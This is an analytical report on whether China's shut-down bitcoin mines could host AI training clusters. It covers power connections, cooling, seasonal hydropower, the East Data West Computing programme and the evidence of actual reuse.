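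The connection's capacity limits the size of the cluster it could power. Vertiv's *智算中心基础设施演进白皮书* (2024), a white paper from a maker of data-centre power equipment, draws on interviews with nearly 50 Chinese engineers. It estimates that 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips, in servers of eight, need 15 to 20 megavolt-amperes of capacity, or roughly 15 to 20 MW. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs more than 100 MW. The 10-kilovolt lines from a public substation aren't practical for that much power, so the owner has to build a 110-kilovolt connection. Campuses of 200 MW or more need 220 kilovolts.

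The mining projects that Inner Mongolia closed averaged about 17 MW, which by this measure could have powered a cluster of roughly 8,000 H100s. A typical station on Yunnan's list, at a little under 1 MW, could power 400 or 500, enough for a research group but far too few to train a leading model.

The big farms in Sichuan were larger. The owner of the Heishui mine told Caixin that his farms, more than ten of them, produced 70 to 80 bitcoins a day in peak season. That was about 8% of the world's output. With machines of average efficiency, the farms would have drawn about 1.15 gigawatts (GW), or up to 115 MW each. Industry insiders estimated that he used one-eighth of the electricity in Sichuan's mines, which works out to just under 50 MW per farm if the province's mines drew 3.9 GW at their peak. At least one of these claims must be inaccurate, but under either, a farm would have left behind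 a connection in the tens of megawatts, which is worth having.

Such a connection may still be fragile. According to Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI*, an analyst's blog post, mines often rely on one or two transmission lines and a few substation transformers. The trade magazine DCD reported that Applied Digital, another American miner that moved into AI, lost money in early 2024 after faulty transformers caused a long outage at its North Dakota data centre. A new owner can keep the substation, but will probably have to add a second transformer or line and replace most of the equipment between the substation and the computers.

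### The building and its cooling

The Helios site in west Texas is about the best case for keeping a mine's building. It opened in 2022 as a 180 MW mine, and Galaxy Digital later bought it and leased it to CoreWeave. According to *Reinventing Helios for the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure*, by the builder Clayco, the crew kept the structural shell but raised the 320-metre building by about 70 centimetres to fit new cables and pipes. They also strengthened the foundations and installed more than 120 prefabricated electrical rooms and 95 chiller units. The work took about 18 months, with up to 1,350 people on site, some in temporary housing. Clayco is advertising its own work, but The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* confirms that Galaxy delivered the promised computing capacity of 133 MW.

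Applied Digital put up a new building for AI at Ellendale, North Dakota, rather than converting a mining shed, and kept its mining business. The main thing it carried over from mining was access to cheap wind power.

A converted site also has less power left for computers. Corey Needles, who runs the data-centre business of the former miner Northern Data, told DCD that a 55 MW mine would provide at most half that capacity as a high-grade data centre on the same land. The share was larger at Helios, where 133 MW of about 200 MW was available for computers. Cooling and electrical losses take much of the rest. Space is also a problem, because denser racks need more electrical equipment. At 16 kilowatts (kW) per rack, this equipment takes up about as much floor as the computers, according to Vertiv.

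Chinese mining halls are unlikely to be easier to convert than Helios. The Heishui hall used fans for cooling, whereas dense AI racks need liquid cooling and a strong floor. Vertiv puts the floor strength for liquid-cooled equipment at 18 kilonewtons per square metre or more, compared with 12 under a common data-centre standard. Huawei lists its newest AI cabinet at 1,700 kilograms, or about 20 kilonewtons per square metre of floor beneath it. A concrete slab on the ground might support that, but an upper floor built for mining machines probably would not.

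Reusing a mine's buildings saves little compared with the total cost of an AI data centre. Core Scientific put the cost of converting its Denton buildings at $635 million in a 2024 filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, part of a directory of AI data centres, estimates the capital cost of the site at $9.9 billion for 262 MW of computing power. The filing may leave out later work, but the buildings can hardly be more than a modest share of the total, and most of the rest must be chips and other equipment. The conversion took about 20 months, from November 2024 to July 2026, although the filing had given a completion date at the end of 2025.

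Conversion also doesn't save much time. Epoch AI finds that buildings at one purpose-built campus in Inner Mongolia took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. An old mine might therefore save a Chinese developer a few months of construction. Its main advantage would be its existing grid connection, if the wait for a new one is long.

### What Chinese chips require

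Nvidia's recent systems draw 130 kW or more per rack, which is more than any mining hall could handle, and Smolaks expects systems above 500 kW by the end of 2027. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design by the server maker Supermicro for Nvidia's Rubin generation, provides 227 kW of cooling per rack. But the surrounding air matters less than it used to. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that liquid at 45°C carries away all the heat from the Rubin chips, so the hall can be warm and outdoor coolers can do most of the cooling without using up water.

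Huawei's Ascend chips, now widespread in Chinese clusters, started at much lower densities. The table gives Vertiv's figures for the Ascend 910B and the two Nvidia systems, and Huawei's own for the Atlas 950. The last column divides the makers' peak speeds at 16-bit precision by rack power. One petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second.

| Rack | Chips | Power | Cooling | Petaflops per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
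| Huawei Ascend 910B, two servers | 16 | 11.2 kW | Air | No figure |
| Nvidia H100, two servers and network switches | 16 | 24 kW | Air | 0.67 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120 kW | Liquid | 1.5 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 64 | About 100 kW | Liquid and air | 0.31 |

A mining hall with good filters and new wiring could probably hold the air-cooled 910B racks. This is technically the easiest conversion and would change the building least. Later Huawei systems pack chips more densely. The CloudMatrix384 puts 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 computing racks, or 32 per rack, according to *StrataCL* (2026), and the Atlas 950 puts twice as many chips in each rack.

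Other Chinese manufacturers are selling "supernodes", large groups of chips connected by a network fast enough that they work almost as one machine. Sugon showed a 100,000-chip cluster at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Lenovo had supernodes there too, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). So a Chinese operator who wants current domestic hardware needs much the same building as an Nvidia customer.

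The operator also needs more electricity. For the same peak speed, an Atlas 950 cabinet uses about twice as much power as the H100 racks and five times as much as the GB200. These figures slightly understate Huawei's power use because they omit the separate cabinets that link the system together. Cheap power is therefore worth more to a Chinese operator than to an American one, but a power connection of a given size supports a smaller cluster.

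Techzine reports that a full Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips in 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets, on about 1,000 square metres of floor. (Huawei's current product page lists configurations of up to 1,024 chips.) Floor space would hardly be a problem, but the computing cabinets alone would draw 12.8 MW. With the same overhead as Helios, the site would need about 19 MW, more than the average closed mine in Inner Mongolia had.

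### Networks and staff

The fast network inside a cluster comes with the computers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes three networks in Huawei's system: one joins the chips within a supernode, another joins supernodes to each other, and a third connects them to the rest of the data centre. A mine has nothing it could use for the first two. It would have to add a proper fibre line for the third, but training doesn't need an exceptional one. At 10 gigabits per second, 100 terabytes of training data would arrive in about 22 hours, and the operator could also bring the data on disks. Chatbots and other real-time services depend far more on a good line.

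Staff are harder to find in a mountain valley, and a mine's former employees would be of limited help. Adam Sullivan, Core Scientific's chief executive, told DCD that even his large mines had needed people from traditional data centres. Smolaks reports that companies converting mines have also hired engineers and builders with experience of very large projects.

### Interruptions that training can survive

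Training needs less backup power than most computing because programs regularly save checkpoints of the model and resume from the last one after a failure. Vertiv therefore classes training as an interruptible load, unlike answering users' queries. Applied Digital's technology chief made the same point to DCD and hoped to save a lot of money on generators. Sullivan says some customers accept losing a minute or two of work, which can cut the usual construction cost of $10 to $12 million per megawatt by a few million dollars.

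The industry has not fully accepted this. AI data centres often install backup generators that can supply 1.2 to 2 times the power their computers need, according to Creative Strategies, and Galaxy built Helios with spare capacity in nearly all its systems. An operator willing to lose a day of training now and then could manage with much less, so a mine's lack of generators is not a serious obstacle to training.

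Swings in demand are a bigger problem at an isolated dam. Mining machines draw steady power, but according to Vertiv, a training cluster can jump from 10% of its rated power to 80% or more, with spikes of up to 150% that last a few hundredths of a second at most. At one large AI centre outside China, engineers saw the voltage and frequency fluctuate when the site ran on diesel generators instead of the grid.

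Small hydropower stations would have similar trouble because their gates and turbines take time to respond. *Tertiary Regulation of Cascaded Run-of-the-River Hydropower in the Islanded Renewable Power System* (2020) models a real network of small dams in Aba's Xiaojin county as cut off from the main grid. Four of the smaller plants supply between 2.6 and 4.2 MW each, and in the dry season the dams can't meet local demand without solar power. A training cluster on such a network would need large batteries to smooth its load and would still be short of energy in winter.

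### The dry season

Checkpoints don't help with a power shortage that lasts for months. Yunnan has about five rainy months, from June to October, and five dry ones, from December to April, with May and November in between, according to S&P Global (2023). In Sichuan, the rain usually starts in May, peaks from June to September and eases off in October.

Consider a hypothetical 50 MW hydropower site that runs at full output for five months and at 30% for the other seven. Its average output is

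(5 × 50 MW + 7 × 15 MW) ÷ 12 ≈ 30 MW.

Without a grid supply or storage, though, the dam's guaranteed output is only 15 MW. This assumes that dry-season output is 30% of capacity. At 50%, the average would be 35 MW and the guaranteed output 25 MW. At 10%, the average would be 24 MW and the guaranteed output 5 MW. The guaranteed output depends much more on this assumption than the average does, so a dam's annual output is a poor guide to the size of cluster it can support. Across Yunnan, hydropower utilisation was below 50% in the dry season of early 2023, even with large dams with reservoirs included.

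With 15 MW available every month, the site could run roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s. If the operator instead used Atlas 950 cabinets and had about 10 MW left for computers, it could run about 6,400 Huawei chips, which have the combined peak speed of about 3,100 H100s.

Storing summer power for the winter would take about 75 gigawatt-hours, far more than data-centre batteries can hold, as they last only minutes. A large reservoir can store enough, but only 42% of China's hydropower plants have a major one, according to Peng and Chia (2024). The grid could also cover the winter shortfall if the site has a connection and the province has power to spare. Yunnan often has none to spare. S&P Global reports that long-term agreements give priority to exports to other provinces, and in February 2023 the province again rationed power to its aluminium smelters.

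Miners solved this problem by trucking their machines to Xinjiang every autumn. AI operators are unlikely to move 1.7-tonne cabinets full of coolant pipes twice a year. Leaving the cabinets idle would also be expensive, whereas miners could afford idle months because their machines were comparatively cheap. At Denton's cost of about $38 million per megawatt of computing power, equipping the 50 MW site, with 33 MW for computers, would cost around $1.3 billion. On average over the year, about 41% of that equipment would be idle, and no discount on summer electricity is likely to make up for it.

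An operator who cared more about secrecy than cost might accept the waste that comes with seasonal power. The full 50 MW could run 20,000 to 27,000 H100s for the five wet months, enough for a substantial training run. Seasonal supply is therefore stronger evidence against a viable business than against a single well-funded project.

### When the wet season fails

Even the summer supply was not secure. On 16 May 2021, five days before the central government spoke out against mining, the State Grid in Aba told energy-intensive businesses to limit their power use until further notice, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021). The order applied to everyone in Sichuan's hydropower demonstration zones. May had been unusually hot and dry, and China's limits on coal made it harder to buy power from the north. The flow of water into the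 dams was about 30% below that of earlier dry years, according to Wu's *“Power rationing” will soon arrive during the “flood season”* (2021).

Bitcoin's three-day average hashrate fell to 145 EH/s, nearly 20% below its level in early May. The cap can't account for the whole drop, because some machines were on their yearly move from Xinjiang, and Wu also mentions inspections. But the cap does show that the grid company could cut supply to the mines at short notice, without any policy against bitcoin.

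An AI company in the same zone would have had to cut its power use as well. Wu writes that Sichuan restricted "data centres", though many of these may have been mines. Local mine operators expected the situation to improve after 25 May, and a training run could survive a pause of that length. The drought of August 2022 was far worse. Important reservoirs were too low to run their turbines, and hydropower output was half what it had been a year earlier, according to Dialogue Earth. Sichuan's government activated the highest level of its power-shortage plan for the first time, Sixth Tone reports.

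Coal power can also be interrupted. After the Xinjiang coal-mine accident of April 2021, safety inspections cut off power in part of the region, and the world's hashrate fell from 218 to 165 EH/s, according to the Chinese-language outlet ABMedia's *中國最大算力聚集地停電,比特幣全網算力大跌超 20%* (2021). An investor quoted in the article said that data centres had shut down along with the mines, and expected recovery to take about a week. A training cluster can resume work after a week-long outage, so this is a smaller problem than the water shortage that reduces hydropower every winter.

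### Ranking the sites

The table compares a coal-powered industrial park with a remote site beside a dam. Its judgements on fibre and staff are inferred from each site's location.

| Test | Coal-powered park in Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia | Remote hydropower site in Sichuan or Yunnan |
|---|---|---|
| Power in every month | Passes, with a risk of short outages | Fails without a large reservoir or firm grid supply |
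| Connection of 15 MW or more | Many pass | Large Sichuan farms pass; Yunnan's small stations fail |
| Steady power under a fluctuating load | Passes on the public grid | Fails off the grid, unless the owner adds large batteries |
| Building and cooling | Fails without rebuilding, except perhaps for air-cooled chips | Fails for the same reason, and builders are harder to bring in |
| Fibre and staff | Probably passes where data centres already operate | Doubtful |

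The most suitable former mines are inside industrial parks that already had a data centre, a strong substation and other large customers. Standalone coal-powered mines come next, provided their connections can carry at least 15 MW. Both kinds would still need permission to use the energy, and that permission was hard to get in Inner Mongolia in 2021.

Large Sichuan farms on the public grid rank third. They could support a small cluster all year, or a larger one if the grid company promised winter power. A hall without a grid connection is a much weaker candidate, because a developer who has to build a connection might as well build it closer to a city. The stations of around 1 MW and the concrete pads left behind by container mines rank last, because they are almost useless for a large cluster.

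## East Data West Computing compared with the mining map

On 24 May 2021, three days after the central government called for action against bitcoin mining, four Chinese agencies adopted a plan to send part of the country's computing to regions with plentiful energy. Most hubs in the programme, East Data West Computing, are not where the mines were, and officials had been planning western data centres for years before the ban. Both facts weaken the apparent link between the programme and the electricity the miners left behind. By 2026, however, a large amount of AI computing had gone to Inner Mongolia and more was going to Xinjiang, the two regions whose former mines would be easiest to convert.

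### The plan and its hubs

An official of the NDRC, China's central planning agency, explained on the State Council's website that most of the country's data centres were in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had renewable power to spare. The East Data West Computing plan named eight regions as national computing hubs. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia are in the north and west. The other four hubs cover big urban areas: Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao bay area, and Chengdu and Chongqing in the south-west. According to Liu (2021), a policy briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho, the plan put into effect guidance from December 2020, and data centres outside the hubs were to concentrate on local needs. The NDRC and three other departments approved the four urban hubs in February 2022, which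 completed the layout and launched the programme.

Within the hubs, the planners picked ten clusters, districts where new data centres should gather. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* gives their locations. Inner Mongolia's is at Horinger, just south of the regional capital, Hohhot. Guizhou's is at Gui'an, Gansu's at Qingyang and Ningxia's at Zhongwei, while Chengdu and Chongqing have one each. The other four serve the eastern cities from Zhangjiakou, near Beijing; Shaoguan, north of Guangzhou; Wuhu, in Anhui; and a zone on the edge of Shanghai. Sinocities also counts Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has plenty of data centres but is probably not an official cluster.

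The planners sorted computing by how soon someone needs the result. The northern and western hubs would take background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, while the urban hubs would take work that needs a fast connection, such as telemedicine and factory control, China Daily reported at the launch. Distance matters because light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so data sent 2,000 kilometres takes at least 10 milliseconds to arrive. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by six government agencies and translated into English by CSET, set a target for links between clusters of no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum delay, or 15 milliseconds over that distance. That delay could matter to a self-driving car but makes no difference to a training run, provided all the chips are at one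 site.

The planners did not assign AI training to the west in 2021, but it suits remote sites for the same reason (Stokols 2025, *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*). By October 2023 the six agencies wanted AI computing centres concentrated in the western hubs and in places that already had a strong AI industry.

### The rules on power and efficiency

New data centres in the hubs have to cover more than 80% of their electricity use with renewable power. The government at first asked them to strive for this and later told them to ensure it, according to the ratings agency Dagong Credit. The requirement applies to a whole year's consumption, and owners can meet it by buying green certificates, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a Bloomberg report. A data centre can therefore use coal power on a windless night and still comply, and so could a converted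 bitcoin mine in one of Inner Mongolia's coal-powered industrial parks.

Efficiency rules concern a ratio called PUE, a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. The average for China's largest data centres was 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. At that average, a site whose computers use 100 MW would need 134 MW in total.

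Operators in the hubs also have to keep a minimum share of their capacity in use, and large projects now need central government approval before construction starts. Anyone who converted a big mine inside a hub and followed these rules would leave a record with the central government, so an undeclared cluster there would need either an exemption or a false description of the project.

### The hubs and the mining provinces

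Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia hosted nearly nine-tenths of China's bitcoin mining. Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, three of the four northern and western hubs, had very little.

| Mining province | Place in the original programme | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Hub, with a cluster at Horinger | About one-seventh of China's AI computing |
| Sichuan | Part of the Chengdu–Chongqing hub, with a cluster in Chengdu | Unchanged |
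| Xinjiang | None | Pilot region for planning computing and power together |
| Yunnan | None | No hub |

The two maps overlap most in Inner Mongolia. Miners there drew an estimated 0.75 to 1.1 GW, or 12% to 17% of the miners' national total of 6.4 GW. By May 2026 the region had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Running all of it at full load with a PUE of 1.34 would take about 0.6 GW if it were as efficient as Nvidia's H100 racks, or about 1.3 GW if it were as efficient as Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. AI computing in Inner Mongolia may therefore need about as much power as mining once did. This isn't evidence of reuse, because the two loads are five years apart and the region has added a lot of wind and solar power in the meantime.

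In Sichuan, the computing cluster and the former bitcoin mines overlap mainly at the provincial level. The cluster is in Chengdu, while the 26 mining projects that the province named in 2021 were in outlying prefectures and cities. A dam with a grid connection can supply power to Chengdu, but a data centre there cannot use the miners' halls and substations. One small AI site is in a former bitcoin-mining area, at the Lianghekou hydropower station in Ganzi. It opened in December 2025 and has 2,000 Chinese chips in tunnels left from the dam's construction, according to People's Daily (2026). Its six computing modules draw 1.4 MW.

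Xinjiang's position has changed since 2022. The network still had eight official hubs in October 2026, but it now also includes three regions for coordinating computing with power supply, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建* (2026). Yicai does not name the three. Xinjiang is very likely one of them, because ECNS's *Xinjiang harnesses green energy strengths to build new computing power hub* (2026) describes it as a pilot region for the same purpose. Xinjiang is also formally linked to an existing hub. A June 2026 plan from Chongqing's government, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), supports a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang with clusters of more than 10,000 chips. *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that Chongqing already sends data 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang to train models on wind and solar power. 热米娜 (2026), writing in an official statistics newspaper, calls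 the region a key point in the programme's westward extension.

Industrial electricity costs about 0.3 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Xinjiang, against 0.6 to 0.7 in the eastern province of Zhejiang. ECNS also cites an industry estimate that one petaflop of computing uses 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day, which is too high to be useful for estimating a site's power. It equals a constant 100 kilowatts per petaflop, whereas an H100 rack needs about 1.5 and an Atlas 950 a little over 3. At 100 kilowatts per petaflop, Inner Mongolia's AI computing alone would need 30 GW.

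Yunnan has no hub and no known tie to one. Its aluminium smelters were already short of electricity, so the province had little reason to invite another large customer.

### Whether officials meant the programme to absorb the miners' power

Some circumstances point to a connection. Bitcoin miners and the programme's planners both wanted cheap energy in the west, and the NDRC had a leading part in both the computing plan in May and the national mining rules in September. Inner Mongolia released its proposed measures against miners on 25 May, the day after the agencies adopted the computing plan and the day before they published it.

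Officials cannot have drawn up the programme to use electricity that the ban had freed. The State Council committee met on Friday 21 May and the plan is dated the following Monday, which is too short a time for four agencies to write a national infrastructure plan. The plan also followed guidance that was already five months old.

The underlying idea was older still. Li Zhanshu, then a leader in Guizhou, proposed the Gui'an development zone in 2011, and the central government approved it in 2014, according to Stokols. China Telecom began work on a data centre near Hohhot in 2011, when bitcoin was still used mainly by hobbyists. By 2013, the industry ministry was discussing climate and energy as grounds for choosing data-centre sites. Inner Mongolia adopted a big-data strategy in 2016, the same year Alibaba opened a large data centre in Zhangjiakou.

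It is harder to rule out that NDRC officials knew early in 2021 that mining was about to shrink and counted on its power when they chose the hubs, but the locations they chose are evidence against this. If they had wanted that power, Xinjiang and Yunnan would have been natural places for hubs, and Sichuan's cluster would have been nearer the dams. Instead, they favoured districts near large cities, or places such as Gui'an and Horinger that already had data centres and fibre. They also didn't describe the hubs as a substitute for mining. When Shen Zhulin, an NDRC director, presented the hubs on 26 May, he listed blockchain among the technologies that data centres would help develop, according to the website of China's State Council. Chinese officials distinguish blockchain from cryptocurrency, so he was not defending miners, but he would have had good reason to avoid the word if he was announcing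 their replacement.

Gansu's policy forbids cryptocurrency mining in the programme's server rooms, Forkast reported. This is weak evidence against a link between the programme and mining, though people sometimes cite it. A government that wanted AI to replace mining would also keep miners out of the new buildings. The policy does suggest that Gansu expected miners to try to move into the data centres, which is the reverse of data centres moving into former mining sites.

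Timing and size count more heavily against the idea. The miners had used 6.4 GW, or about 56 TWh a year, and most of that power became available within a few weeks in the summer of 2021. China's internet data services used a little more than 49 TWh in all of 2024, judging by a comparison from the China Electricity Council, the power industry's trade body, in Yicai Global's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*. The sector would have had to more than double at once to absorb the miners' load. By the time many hub data centres had opened, the power stations had long since found other customers or cut their output.

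The programme's hubs are also meant to use a different kind of surplus, the wind and solar power that the grid can't take. Miners relied on summer hydropower in the south-west and mostly on coal in the north. The wind and solar surplus has been growing. Dagong Credit reports that China used 94.3% of its potential wind generation and 94.8% of its solar in 2025, down from 95.9% and 96.8% the year before. In Zhongwei, a 500 MW solar plant began supplying data centres directly in May 2026, according to Huanqiu (2026). A dedicated line in Inner Mongolia carries power from a 360 MW wind and solar project that should deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 80 MW. Neither project reuses electricity that miners gave up.

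At most, the ban probably helped the programme by freeing up permission to use energy. Closing the mines left room under Inner Mongolia's energy cap for industries that officials there preferred, including data centres. No published document shows that the mines' energy allowance went to data centres, but such a transfer would explain how mining and computing could be linked in one province without sharing any buildings.

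### How much electricity data centres use

The National Energy Administration publishes figures for "internet data services", and they have been rising fast.

| Period in 2026 | Electricity use | Growth on a year earlier | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 22.9 TWh | 44.0% | 10.6 GW |
| January to June | 49.4 TWh | 44% | 11.4 GW |
| January to October | 89.2 TWh | 40.8% | 12.2 GW |
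| October alone | 9.9 TWh | 34.7% | 13.3 GW |

An English version from GMT8 Press wrongly gives the first-quarter figure as 0.229 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 22.9 billion. The correct figure fits the half-year total of 49.4 billion in an official report carried by the Hunan provincial government, which leaves 26.5 billion for the second quarter. The China Electricity Council gives the same 44% growth for the half-year. The later figures come from the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026).

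These services still account for only 1% of China's electricity. Vehicle charging and battery swapping used 18.6 TWh in October, nearly twice as much as these services, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). But the services used about 26 TWh more in the first ten months of the year than in the same period of 2025, an average increase of 3.5 GW. At that pace, the sector takes less than two years to add as much demand as all Chinese bitcoin mining.

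The same agency's first annual report on AI and energy gives a much larger figure, 170 TWh used by computing centres in 2025, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*. The monthly series comes to about 78 TWh for that year when calculated from the growth rates. It may leave out data centres that telecoms companies, banks and other firms run as part of another business, but neither publication explains the difference. The difference amounts to more than 10 GW of average load, well above what all the miners used. An analyst therefore can't find a hidden 100 MW cluster by comparing national totals with a list of known data centres.

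Forecasts for 2030 differ just as much. The National Energy Administration expects 800 TWh, or 6% of national consumption. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 329 TWh, or 2.4%, according to Inc. Russia. Part of the gap comes from different starting points, since BloombergNEF's growth rate of 151% implies about 131 TWh today. Most of it comes from different views of how fast AI will grow.

### How much computing moved west

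The programme's success is disputed. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. It cites a 2025 ranking by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The ten provinces and cities with the most computing were, in order, Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the west, and only Inner Mongolia had been a mining centre.

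Their explanation is that cheap electricity matters less than officials thought. The NDRC had argued that power can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But the chips and the building cost far more than running them, and a ChinaTalk colleague estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400 MW site. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai. At full load, a 400 MW site there would save about 4.7 billion yuan, or nearly $700 million, over three years. That saving is small compared with the cost of equipping the site, which is well over $10 billion. Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. A 2021 survey found 87.5% of China's data-centre workers in the north, east and south of the country.

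ChinaTalk is persuasive about where computing was in 2025, but less persuasive about where it is going. Electricity use by computing in Inner Mongolia grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, according to am730, compared with 33.3% around Beijing. At those rates, it grew to 4.6 times its starting level in Inner Mongolia and 2.4 times around Beijing. Internet data services in Guizhou used 95% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, S&P Global reports. In Zhejiang, computing centres used 26% more electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026), while the national figure rose 44%.

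The paper also suggests that western data centres mostly answer AI queries from the thinly populated region around them. This can't be true of Inner Mongolia, which has about one-seventh of China's AI computing and less than 2% of its people. It doesn't fit Qingyang, in Gansu, either. In early 2025, Stokols described Gansu and Ningxia as underdeveloped hubs that might struggle to attract investment, but by October 2026 CCTV was crediting Qingyang with more than a quarter of the text processed by China's independent AI models. CCTV is state television, so it has good reason to flatter the programme, and it doesn't say how this share was measured. But even a much smaller share would be more than Gansu's own residents need.

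BloombergNEF's data support the same conclusion. More than half of China's data-centre projects are now in the north and north-west, and the firm expects that area to have the largest share of capacity by 2028 and about a third by 2030. The AI companies DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centres of at least 1 GW there. Projects can be delayed or fail, and some of those in the "north" may be close to Beijing. UDN's *中國邊疆算力輸出 可望擴大* makes a stronger claim, that the west supplied over 70% of new computing power after 2021. This is doubtful, because the article also puts growth at 30% a year. Five years of growth at that rate, with 70% of it in the west, would give the west more than half of all Chinese computing power, which is hard to reconcile with CAICT's ranking.

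BloombergNEF found that in some regions data centres can take longer to connect to the grid than to build. A developer who took over an old mine's connection could avoid that wait. The Yangtze delta still leads the firm's ranking of competitiveness, but high prices and energy quotas will limit its growth, so some developers will go west because they can get permission to use power there, rather than because it is cheaper.

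However, purpose-built halls already have a lot of empty space. ChinaTalk cites a state newspaper's account of an AI centre outside one western city where less than half the racks held equipment and the installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time, so the site was doing less than 15% of the computing it had room for. Only seven provinces filled more than 75% of their racks, according to CAICT's 2026 figures in UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. A company that wants cheap room for air-cooled chips can rent some of this space, with fibre and cooling in place, instead of rebuilding a mining shed. The newest liquid-cooled systems may not fit these halls either, which could be why Dagong Credit finds both shortages and long-idle capacity.

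China's AI computing reached 2,185,000 petaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. That is roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents by peak speed. Yicai reports that a state platform for tracking computing covered 1,450,000 petaflops by late August, about two-thirds of the June total. Officials include the other third in their count, so a data centre's absence from the platform is poor evidence that someone is hiding it.

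A training cluster can also be well hidden inside a government-backed hub, where one more data centre attracts little attention. A data-centre executive told Stokols in 2024 that his firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, which was probably training AI models on Nvidia chips that American export controls barred from China. This is a single anonymous account, but if it is right, the operator did not need an abandoned bitcoin mine to avoid notice.

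## The record of reuse in the four mining provinces

News reports and official plans describe dozens of AI data centres in the former mining provinces, but none identifies a bitcoin mine that became one. Nearly all the sites they describe in any detail are new buildings, and several also have new power supplies. This is fairly good evidence that conversion was not common. It can't rule out a few cases, because the company filings, tenders and official lists of closed mines that would record them have not yet been searched systematically. It is better reported that miners moved into data centres with spare room.

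### Four degrees of reuse

An AI data centre and a former mine may share a building or substation, an industrial park, a power source, or only a province. The table is ordered from the strongest link to the weakest.

| Shared with the mine | What would prove it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Building or substation | A lease, tender or company filing that names both tenants, or dated images of the same roof and transformers before and after the change | A "big data" firm that was itself a mine under another name |
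| Industrial park | A closure notice naming the park, plus an investment approval for an AI site with an address there | The size of the park, since some cover thousands of square kilometres |
| Power source | A supply contract or dedicated line from a power station that had supplied miners | The public grid, where every customer draws on every power station |
| Province | Provincial statistics on computing and on past mining | Coincidence, since a large province can easily have both |

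A site with a strong link to former mining may lack the weaker ones. A company might take over a mining hall in a coal-powered park but buy its electricity from a new wind farm, reusing the miners' building but not their power. An AI centre beside a dam might use the miners' old power supply in a different building.

Reuse is usually easier to disprove than to prove. A photograph of new foundations shows that a building was not reused, and a start date well before 2021 shows that a project was not a response to the ban.

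Satellite images can help with both tasks. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, a public record of large AI sites, covers a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's analysts used an image from 18 August 2026 to judge that one building was operating, because its structure was complete and some cooling fans showed coloured streaks, a sign that they were turning. They estimate that the campus has 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing and a computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100 chips.

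Chillers and backup generators would be better evidence of a converted mine than running fans, which wouldn't be enough because mines have them too. Most mines lacked chillers and backup generators, and AI data centres usually add them. An analyst would still need a document showing that the earlier tenant was a miner.

### Inner Mongolia

Most of Inner Mongolia's computing is in Hohhot, whose main cluster is at Horinger, and in Ulanqab, a city between Hohhot and Beijing. Hohhot had more than 122,000 petaflops early in 2026, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026). Ulanqab had 68,000 petaflops a year earlier and expected to reach 120,000 by the end of 2025, according to Li and Yuan's *Inner Mongolia leads way in green computing, data storage* (2025). If Ulanqab met that target, the two cities held about three-quarters of the 315,000 petaflops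 that Global Times reported for the whole region in May 2026.

The companies there are well known, and none is a bitcoin-mining firm. Sinocities lists China Mobile, Huawei and several national banks among those with data centres open or planned at Horinger, and Apple, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou at Ulanqab. 廉 (2026), writing in an official statistics newspaper, reports that by mid-2026 Hohhot also had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, including one belonging to Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

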